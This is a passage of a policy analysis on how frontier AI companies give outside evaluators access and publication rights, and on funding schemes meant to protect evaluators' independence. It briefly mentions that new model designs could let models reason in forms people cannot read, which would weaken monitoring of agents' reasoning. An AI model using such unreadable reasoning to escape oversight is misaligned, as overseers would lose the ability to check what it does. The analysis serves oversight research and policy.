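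In September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Despite these pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to two people who spoke anonymously to Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

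Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

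These replies contradict the anonymous account less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports, but an evaluator could reasonably regard a broad power to redact as significant control. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that companies gain leverage over reports by controlling access, and that evaluators understand their privileged access "comes at a cost".

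### The two embedded programmes

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October 2026, and OpenAI signed its four agreements on 16 November. The table compares what is public about both companies' terms. Apollo Research has described its terms in the most detail, and the other assessors at OpenAI may have different ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR in the highest of three tiers; SecureBio in the lowest; Faculty at an early stage | Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
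| Team | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo, for four months |
| Access | METR: company hardware, office space and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material selected for each assessment, such as models in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems |
| Off limits | METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything outside each assessor's agreed access; critics say this includes the internal messaging system |
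| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo: approved contacts; it must involve OpenAI before discussing matters of substance with anyone else |
| Permission to publish | Required in the lowest tier but not in the upper two | Assessors publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Redactions | METR: narrowly defined; METR may question them publicly without revealing what they cover | Apollo: for confidentiality, not simply because a finding is unfavourable; Apollo may explain how they limit its conclusions |

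Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told French readers that the company would not be able to silence the six evaluators. This is true of METR's conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto, but less true of the evidence, which Anthropic heavily redacted in METR's 11-week inquiry. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. In such cases, an evaluator's right to question a redaction publicly is less useful, because readers can't tell what the dispute is about.

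Evaluators in the lowest tier are the most exposed to pressure. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Reuters, Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after the review. A trial period is a sensible way to find out whether an evaluator can keep secrets, but SecureBio knows that Anthropic will read its review before deciding, even if Anthropic does not intend to punish criticism.

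METR takes part in both programmes, which shows how much its access depends on the company. At Anthropic, its team can use many of the systems that the company's own risk assessors use. At OpenAI, its main assessment covers one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, METR would set its own priorities within that run and could sample saved versions of the model and records of its behaviour. METR would have no agreed right to examine an earlier run, even if the same model had behaved worse in it.

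#### What Apollo may repeat

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo asks OpenAI for a formal statement, and OpenAI declines. Apollo can then look for the gap in the monitoring records. If its access agreement doesn't cover those records, it can report only that OpenAI would not confirm a point that mattered to the assessment. A reader might suspect something worse than the truth, which gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate.

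The rule also gives the company a fair chance to correct mistakes and rumours from its engineers before they appear in a report. Employees may speak more freely if they know that Apollo won't publish a careless remark. The rule's main weakness is that OpenAI decides which informal remarks can be used as evidence without further work.

### Why companies limit access and publication

Competition is the companies' most obvious reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how Anthropic trains its models could save OpenAI months of work, and vice versa. Their planned share sales may value them at trillions of dollars, so a leak could be very expensive.

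Anthropic presents some of its secrecy, including its redactions of METR's inquiry, as a safety measure. If faster development is dangerous, as Amodei argues, the harm from publishing a method for speeding it up could outweigh the benefit of transparency. Anthropic also argues that malicious actors could exploit some of its safety information. It proposes showing evaluators what it can't show the public and letting them report their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

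The arguments for excluding customer data and legal advice are strong. Customers have not agreed to let METR read their files, and most questions about a model's behaviour don't require them. An inquiry into how people misuse a model would be harder without customer data, though the company could remove names first. Lawyers also have growing reason to be cautious, because an evaluator's findings could become evidence in a lawsuit. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in the week of its November announcement over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents.

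Excluding model architecture is more debatable. Architecture is valuable to competitors, but it can also affect safety. Companies monitor their agents partly by reading the reasoning that the models write in words, and a new design might let a model do more of that reasoning in numbers that people can't read. An evaluator who doesn't know the design may find it harder to judge how long the monitoring will keep working.

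A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between trade secrets and evidence of risk leads to arguments and redactions. For example, in the evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, the details that best explain the speedup are probably also the ones competitors would most like to copy. A company could therefore have good reasons to redact the most important evidence, but a dishonest company could give the same reasons. Readers have to rely on the evaluator, who has seen the material, to tell them whether the company's reasons are honest.

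### Does OpenAI's programme fall short of Altman's promise?

In September, Altman promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of them seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. There they would see what employees tell one another, including problems that nobody has thought to mention to them.

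Von Arx objects to the list of approved contacts because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. A researcher who has noticed something worrying may not be on Apollo's list. She can still approach Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing the matter with her in detail. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff, and Apollo's terms fall far short of that.

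OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people not yet on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad and Von Arx may both be right. An assessor can have deep access to one training run and none to the rest of the company. This may be enough to answer an agreed question about that run, and irrelevant access would create security risks for little benefit. But an employee can follow a problem from one team to another, which is much of what makes employee-like access useful. Under the published terms, OpenAI's assessors can do this only if OpenAI agrees to extend their access.

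Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion. He welcomed the choice of credible partners and thought the programme might well satisfy the White House accord, which contains no rules for how companies should conduct these reviews. But he noticed that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, and took this as a sign of retreat. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so the next ones will better show whether it is retreating.

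### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face inquiry, and that Balesni had also worked on the company's investigation.

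Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denied. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

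OpenAI denied punishing the three researchers for their views. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported the company's statement that an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It told NPR that all three had broken the rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It has not said publicly what they did.

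Korbak doubts the reason he says OpenAI gave for firing him. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he thought the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni also believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its commercial interests. Contact with evaluators may have been the cause, a pretext or one part of a genuine breach. We can't tell which from the public evidence, which consists mainly of the researchers' accounts of conversations and OpenAI's general statements.

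In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz accepted that OpenAI might have legal or ethical reasons for not explaining itself, but he expected the dismissals to discourage others from speaking. Whoever is right, an employee who knows only that an evaluator's main contact lost his job, and that he blames how he talked to the evaluator, will probably tell the next evaluator less. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Evaluators had already asked for protection from retaliation in their open letter, but protecting only evaluators would not help the employees who inform them.

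Apollo's list of approved contacts may partly meet the researchers' request. Someone on the list knows that OpenAI wants her to talk to Apollo, even if she doesn't know exactly how much she may say. But the list may make people who aren't on it more reluctant to come forward.

Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and METR was among the four assessors in November. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. It may have been protecting its relationship with OpenAI, but it may also have known nothing useful about a personnel investigation, or its confidentiality agreement may have barred it from commenting.

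### Capture through a shared outlook

An evaluator with secure access and complete freedom to publish could still share the company's assumptions. Many evaluators and company safety researchers have read the same papers and worry about the same disasters, so they may agree too quickly on which risks matter, what counts as good evidence and how much danger is acceptable. The evaluator then doesn't feel she is holding back, because the objection never occurs to her.

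Embedded evaluators mostly work with a company's safety staff, who often disagree with its leaders. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. An evaluator who befriends and admires the safety staff might become harsher about the company's leaders and more lenient about the monitoring system her friends built. Her reports would sound critical, so few readers would suspect capture.

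Direct evidence on this in AI is lacking. METR thanks company staff in its reports, but that proves very little, since researchers routinely thank people who help them. Researchers would have to compare judgements to detect capture, and three kinds of comparison look practical.

- **Changing the company's name.** Researchers could give evaluators a set of safety claims with the identifying details removed, and tell half of them at random that the claims come from their host company and the other half that they come from a competitor. If evaluators accept more claims under the host's name, they are favouring the host.
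- **Comparing insiders with outsiders.** Loyalty to the whole industry would not show up in the first test, because evaluators would be equally lenient under every name. Researchers could ask people from other fields, such as aviation safety or insurance, to judge the same evidence and list the questions they would want answered. Questions that many outsiders raise and no evaluator does would point to shared assumptions.
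- **Following evaluators over time.** Researchers could test evaluators before they join a company and again six months later, along with colleagues who stayed outside. Suppose the embedded group's rejection rate falls from 60% to 45% and the other group's from 60% to 55%. The posting would then be associated with an extra fall of 10 percentage points.

The embedded group had only six people, so one evaluator whose rejection rate fell by an extra 60 points could account for that whole difference. Researchers would have to combine results from several companies and years to be confident.

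A gap between insiders and outsiders would also be hard to interpret. An aviation expert may reject a claim about an AI model because she doesn't understand how engineers trained it, while an embedded evaluator may accept it because he has seen the proof. The test should therefore include some claims that the researchers already know to be false. If embedded evaluators accept more of the true claims than outsiders do, but no more of the false ones, their time inside has made them better informed. If they also accept more of the false ones, it may have made them too trusting.

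Old drafts are an easier source of evidence. An independent reader could compare every version of METR's May review, starting with the first list of disagreements, count the objections that were removed or softened, and check whether Anthropic had supplied a fact that justified each change. The reader would need permission from both METR and Anthropic, because the early versions contain confidential material.

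## Which arrangements could protect evaluators' independence?

An AI company usually chooses its outside evaluator, and often pays the evaluator and decides what it may see. Reformers have proposed giving some of these roles to a fund, an insurer or a government, but most proposals would transfer only one or two.

An arrangement can change any of the four terms in the inequality *qV* > *dL*. It protects honest evaluators if it makes them harder to drop (a lower *q*) or leaves them with less to lose if they are dropped (a lower *V*). It can also deter softening by making a suppressed finding more likely to come out (a higher *d*) or more damaging to the evaluator when it does (a higher *L*).

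### Standard contracts

The most modest proposals change only the terms of the agreement, and the company still chooses and pays its evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, SecureBio and five other organisations founded in December 2025, recommends its AEF-1 standard as a baseline for agreements with AI companies. According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 rules out payment that depends on the findings. Under the standard, evaluators choose their own methods and disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.

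A shared standard should help new evaluators most. A new evaluator that insists on the right to publish may lose the work to another that doesn't, but if both use the same contract, the company gains nothing by switching. AEF-1 is voluntary, however, so a company can still look for an evaluator that hasn't adopted it.

*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), an open letter that Hinton and others signed in September, calls for protecting evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding arrangements that give them confidence "they will remain funded" after unflattering findings. It doesn't specify who should provide the money or how.

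A company could meet part of this demand by paying in advance. Suppose it put $9 million in escrow for three years' work, and could recover the money only if the evaluator failed to deliver. If the evaluator wrote a harsh report in the first year, it would still be paid for the next two. The pressure would return in the third year, when the evaluator began to hope for another contract. A ten-year contract would delay this pressure, but the company might be stuck with a poor evaluator, and the evaluator's staff would have longer to grow close to the company's.

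Under the letter's proposals, each company would also embed several evaluation organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. This could work as an inexpensive back-check. In the earlier example of an evaluator with a $3 million client, softening the report made financial sense when a suppressed finding had a 10% chance of coming out. If a second evaluator had an independent 50% chance of finding and publishing the same problem, the total chance of it coming out would rise to 55%. Softening would then cost the first evaluator $5.5 million on average, compared with $1.5 million for honesty. This protection disappears if both evaluators soften their reports to please the same client.

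### Rules about who may audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes restrictions on auditors. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. Audit firms would keep audits separate from consulting, and people moving from an auditor to an AI company, or the reverse, would have to observe a cooling-off period.

Because experts are scarce, the proposal would let someone who had recently left an AI company work on a narrow technical question as a subcontractor, but not lead the audit. Brundage and colleagues recognise that a lead auditor might be a front for a subcontractor who did all the real work. They suggest having lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

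Their rule against depending on a single client would be harder to apply. In other fields, regulators often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An evaluator would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit, or seven to stay within 15%, but few companies build frontier models. With four frontier clients at 15% each, it would have to earn the other 40% elsewhere, perhaps by testing smaller companies' products. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit. Any percentage limit would also favour large consultancies over specialist start-ups.

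Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit to enforce such rules by inspecting auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation and standards that the government approves. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal. Inspections would raise both *d* and *L*, because inspectors would look for softened reports and could end an auditor's business. They would affect *q* less, since the company could still replace an auditor it disliked.

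Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this gap, noting that an auditor on a fixed fee may still expect a favourable report to bring more work. In January 2026 they called for progress by the end of the year towards other ways of paying auditors. Anthropic's September deal with Accenture still relied on company fees.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, describes outside assessment in looser terms. It wrote that developers engage assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. It presents outside assessment as a complement to internal work and argues that it may be especially useful for models near a dangerous threshold. The Forum is right that few organisations can do such work securely and that the field lacks technical standards. But letting developers decide when an assessment would be useful also lets them avoid one that would embarrass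 them.

### A voluntary fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that the leading AI companies contribute to a common AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay assessors so that companies no longer pay their own. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million for a company spending $19 billion a year and $50 million for one spending $100 billion. These amounts are roughly what large listed companies pay for financial audits.

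An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This structure is partly meant to avoid trouble with competition law, which can restrict how rivals pool resources. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

The fund would reduce a company's influence over any one evaluator. If one company stopped contributing in anger, the fund could spread the lost funding across all its evaluators.

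However, the fund's managers would have to keep the contributors happy, and could do so by choosing evaluators the companies found agreeable, without asking anyone to change a report. Contributions would be based on capital expenditure, so the risk is greater if one company does most of the spending. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money and bring the founding members together, which would get the fund started quickly but give the industry influence over its initial design.

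A fund also can't make a company give an evaluator access. If the fund chose METR to assess a company that had just dismissed METR, the company would have to accept METR only if it were already obliged to. The founding agreement could include that obligation and a penalty for refusing, but a company could avoid both by leaving the fund.

### A compulsory levy

A law could charge every frontier developer a levy, so that none could opt out. A public body or an independent nonprofit would collect the money, assign an evaluator to each company and pay the evaluator a fixed rate. Developers then couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or save money by dismissing a strict one. This proposal is the closest to the system that reduced false reports in Gujarat.

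Brundage and colleagues list levies among several possible funding models and think that even a small levy could greatly expand the supply of evaluators. They don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

Assigning evaluators would be harder in AI than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure dust in a chimney. Picking at random between METR and SecureBio to test for biological risks would make little sense, since METR's staff lack that expertise. The assigning body would have to match evaluators to questions, and for some questions only one organisation might be qualified. That organisation could be blunt without fear of losing work, but it would face little pressure to improve. Back-checks would matter more in such cases, and the assigning body might have to train or hire people to do them.

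Companies could reasonably object to admitting an evaluator they hadn't chosen, especially one that had just left a competitor. The assigning body could let companies reject evaluators for documented security reasons, and it could publish how often each company did so. If it allowed unlimited rejections, companies would effectively be choosing their evaluators again.

#### What drug companies' fees did to their regulator

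Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies in the United States have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. A company now pays more than $4 million for a full application, and owes the fee even if the FDA rejects the drug. The company can't choose its reviewers or take the application to a more lenient agency.

The fees allowed the FDA to hire hundreds more people, and the agency agreed to deadlines in return. In 2002, the General Accounting Office, which examined federal programmes for Congress, reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The extra staff probably explain much of the drop, though other changes at the FDA may have helped.

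The effect on safety is harder to establish. The General Accounting Office found that companies withdrew about 3.1% of new drugs for safety reasons in the eight years before the fees and 3.5% in the eight years after. Withdrawals are so rare that a difference of this size means little. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed the data. Drugs that are difficult to evaluate may also take longer to review and carry more risk, whatever the deadline.

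If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, the deadlines caused the harm, and could have done so even if reviewers felt no loyalty to the companies paying them. An AI levy could create the same problem if companies agreed to it only in exchange for fast assessments. An evaluator with 20 business days for a difficult test might finish on time by leaving out the hardest part.

The fees also affected what the FDA could work on. The law required the agency to keep up its own spending on drug reviews, which left less money for its other programmes. At first, the FDA could not use the fees to monitor drugs already on the market. Congress loosened that restriction in 2002 and again in 2007. An AI levy that paid only for pre-release tests would similarly leave out risks from models that companies use internally and problems that appear after release.

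Every five years, Congress has to renew the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over the agency's goals and how it will spend the money. The fees now pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency would lose many reviewers if Congress didn't renew them. A company can't punish the reviewer who rejected its drug, but the industry as a whole has a regular opportunity to influence how the agency works.

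Lawmakers could limit that influence by making an AI levy permanent, tying it to developers' revenue, and keeping deadlines and research priorities out of any agreement with the companies. Such a levy might be harder to pass. Drug companies had a reason to accept fees, because they could not sell a drug without the FDA's approval and wanted it sooner. AI companies can release models without anyone's approval, so they would get less for their money.

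### Licensed private verifiers

Other proposals still let the company choose its evaluator, but only from organisations with a government licence. The government would decide how safe AI systems must be, and private "independent verification organisations" would compete to check them. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom turned a related version into model legislation.

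In *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that steady demand would draw engineers and security researchers into evaluation as a profession. Fathom, which Freedman runs, adds that competition would lead verifiers to improve their methods, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work proved inadequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, favours licensing because lawmakers would not have to set detailed technical standards that soon go out of date.

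AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically still select and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition could then reward leniency, as it did among Gujarat's auditors. A licence sets a minimum standard, and the threat of losing it raises *L*, but the government has to discover poor work before it can punish it.

#### The FRONTIER Act

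The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines licensed verifiers with a separate yearly audit. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July contains these rules:

| | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
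| Selection | The developer hires the auditor | The developer hires a verifier with a federal licence |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results | Verifiers must report their funding sources and revenue |
| Interests | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry |
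| Qualifications | Competence in auditing, and experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier-model safety | The government reviews the verifier's methods and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors |
| First recipient of the report | The developer, which publishes a redacted version within 30 days | The developer and the government at the same time |

If an evaluator sends its assessment to the government and the developer at the same time, the developer has less opportunity to get the final text softened, although it may have seen earlier drafts. The yearly audit lacks this protection.

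A verifier must be independent of the AI industry, but it may earn all its fees from AI developers. Under the July text, a new official in the Department of Commerce would write the detailed rules on conflicts and funding. The official could limit a verifier's income from any one developer, or merely ask verifiers to disclose it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

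Under the rule on revoking licences, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved to have inadequate protection against catastrophe. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report real problems. It also gives them a reason to report every possible problem, because a missed flaw could end their business and a false alarm probably would not. Officials might then receive reports with 200 recommended fixes and be unable to tell which ones mattered.

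Large developers would have to pay a registration fee, but the bill's July text limits it to the cost of running the register. Congress could raise the fee and use it to pay verifiers, which would move the bill closer to a levy.

The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act*, listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, and that the full text was still unpublished ten days later. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules, but the revision would preserve state laws that give more protection.

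If the bill doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), it was still unclear what form the Democrats' work on AI would take.

#### Rules in the states, Europe and the White House accord

The July bill was designed to override laws including Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year. The November revision would let Illinois keep any rules on auditors that were stricter than the federal ones.

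As AI Frontiers describes it, California's SB 813 would protect developers from some lawsuits as a reward for meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. That would make a favourable verdict much more valuable to developers, and so give them more reason to look for a lenient verifier. AI Frontiers reported that the bill failed in the 2026 session, though other press coverage described it as signed into law.

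Connecticut has adopted a weaker form of the same incentive. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five verifiers in a multi-year pilot, and their certification will help companies in court but not fully protect them. The pilot could provide useful evidence if the state records which verifier each company chooses and how often each verifier refuses to certify.

California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would let the public report misconduct. The register would make it easier to trace auditors with bad records, but it would not change who hires or pays them.

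Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. Brundage and colleagues note that a company is exempt if it cannot find qualified evaluators. This exemption is understandable while there are so few of them, but a company that dislikes scrutiny has little reason to search hard. Signing is voluntary, and in January 2026 Meta was among the companies that had not signed.

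The White House accord of September 2026 is vaguer than any of these laws. It has no rules for conducting reviews, so it doesn't specify who should pay the auditor, which interests would disqualify an auditor, or what a company must do to change auditors the following year.

### Insurers with money at stake

A proposal in AI Frontiers would replace the verifier a company chooses with an insurer. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would examine the developer, or hire evaluators to do so, and set the premium based on the findings. An insurer that underestimated the risk would pay the claims out of its own capital.

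Koivula and Tlaie describe an early example of combining inspection with insurance. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies.

Boilers suited this arrangement because they exploded often enough for insurers to learn which faults were dangerous, and each explosion caused limited damage. An AI catastrophe could be rare and cost far more than any insurer could pay.

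Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage, and its developer's insurance policy pays at most $2 billion. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $20 million, so it would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on preventing the disaster. An insurer that ignored the risk would have about a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and could meanwhile win customers by charging less than its careful competitors.

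Insurers also pay only for harm their clients are legally liable for, so Koivula and Tlaie think that lower premiums for well-assessed companies would work only alongside clear liability laws. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies. Companies would struggle to meet a legal duty to insure against these risks if no insurer were willing to cover them.

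Supporters of the two private schemes disagree about which should come first. Freedman and Hadfield argue that insurers can't yet price catastrophic AI risks because they have no trusted outside assessments, so verification has to come before insurance. AI Frontiers argues that verification won't be trustworthy until someone with money at risk controls it. An insurer could hire an existing evaluator such as METR, but it might charge very high premiums at first because it would still know little about the risks.

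Insurance would probably be most useful for ordinary harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, because insurers would see many claims and could learn from them. The public might still learn little, because an insurer can use an assessment to set a premium without publishing it. A law could require publication, though the developer might then be less open with the insurer.

### Assessment by government staff

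Governments could employ the evaluators directly, pay them from taxes and choose which companies they examine, so no company could dismiss them or reduce their salaries.

The UK AI Security Institute has shown that a government can build a large team. Brundage and colleagues found that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding in January 2026, while its American counterpart had far fewer resources. But the UK institute's difficulty in testing the final safeguards for GPT-5.5 suggests that money and staff are not enough without a legal right to the necessary access.

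Supporters of private verification argue that agencies understand frontier AI less well than the companies do and can't keep their rules up to date. Brundage and colleagues likewise don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Pay makes the gap in expertise worse, since few civil services can match METR's salaries, let alone OpenAI's.

The stronger objection to public institutes is that they already face political pressure. Lawmakers could give an institute a fixed budget for several years, protect its head from dismissal and let it publish without a minister's approval. A levy on the industry could also fund the institute, as fees pay for the FDA's reviewers. This would make it less dependent on yearly budgets but bring the industry back into discussions about the institute's funding.

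### The proposals compared

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Main protection | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 and the open letter | The company | The company, donors or others | No pay that depends on findings; clearer rights to publish | The company can decline to renew |
| Rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* | The company, from suitable auditors | Usually the company, until another model replaces this | Limits on shares, consulting and reliance on one client | Too few frontier clients to spread income widely |
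| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | AI companies, through voluntary contributions | No direct payment from a company to its evaluator | Companies can leave the fund or influence its managers |
| Compulsory levy | A public body or independent nonprofit | All frontier developers | Companies can neither choose evaluators nor stop paying | Industry lobbying over the rate, deadlines and scope |
| Licensed verifiers | The company, from a list of licence holders | Usually the company | Loss of licence for poor work | Competition to be lenient |
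| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The company, through its premiums | The insurer loses money if it underestimates risk | Losses above the policy limit; private reports |
| Government staff | The government | Taxpayers, or companies through a levy | Companies can't dismiss evaluators | Political pressure and low pay |

These arrangements can be combined, and AEF-1's terms could apply under any of them. For instance, a levy could fund licensed verifiers, a public body could assign them, and government staff could carry out back-checks. This combination would leave companies with little control over their evaluators, but it would need a law, a new institution and more qualified people than the field has now.

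### What would 50 evaluators cost?

A levy of a few hundredths of a percent could pay for a much larger team than any nonprofit has today. Such a team might have 50 full-time evaluators earning an average of $300,000 a year, well below METR's highest advertised salary. If benefits, offices, security and support staff add 50%, each evaluator costs $450,000 a year and the team costs $22.5 million.

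Computing would add to this cost. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free model credits. If the team ran 20 inquiries of that size each year and paid for the credits, it would need another $8 million, for a total of $30.5 million.

The table shows the levy needed if frontier developers' combined yearly revenue is $100 billion or $50 billion, which are round numbers chosen for the example.

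| Average salary | Yearly cost, including overhead and computing | Levy on $100 billion | Levy on $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $23 million | 0.023% | 0.046% |
| $300,000 | $30.5 million | 0.031% | 0.061% |
| $503,000 (METR's highest advertised) | $45.7 million | 0.046% | 0.091% |

At the middle salary and the higher revenue, developers would pay about three cents per $100 of revenue. As a rough check on the cost, the UK institute's £66 million budget comes to at most £660,000 per technical employee, or £33 million for 50. That budget also pays for grants to outside researchers.

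At the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggested, a company with $61 billion in capital spending could pay the full $30.5 million. This would be a poor way to fund the team, because all its money would come from one company. Even if every developer paid the levy, a company with 45% of the industry's revenue would contribute $13.7 million, and it would probably press its views whenever lawmakers reviewed the rate.

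Hiring would take longer than raising the money. Fifty evaluators would be nearly twice METR's technical staff, and METR already struggles to fill its posts. If half of the new team already worked as evaluators elsewhere, the levy would pay for 50 people but add only 25 to the field.
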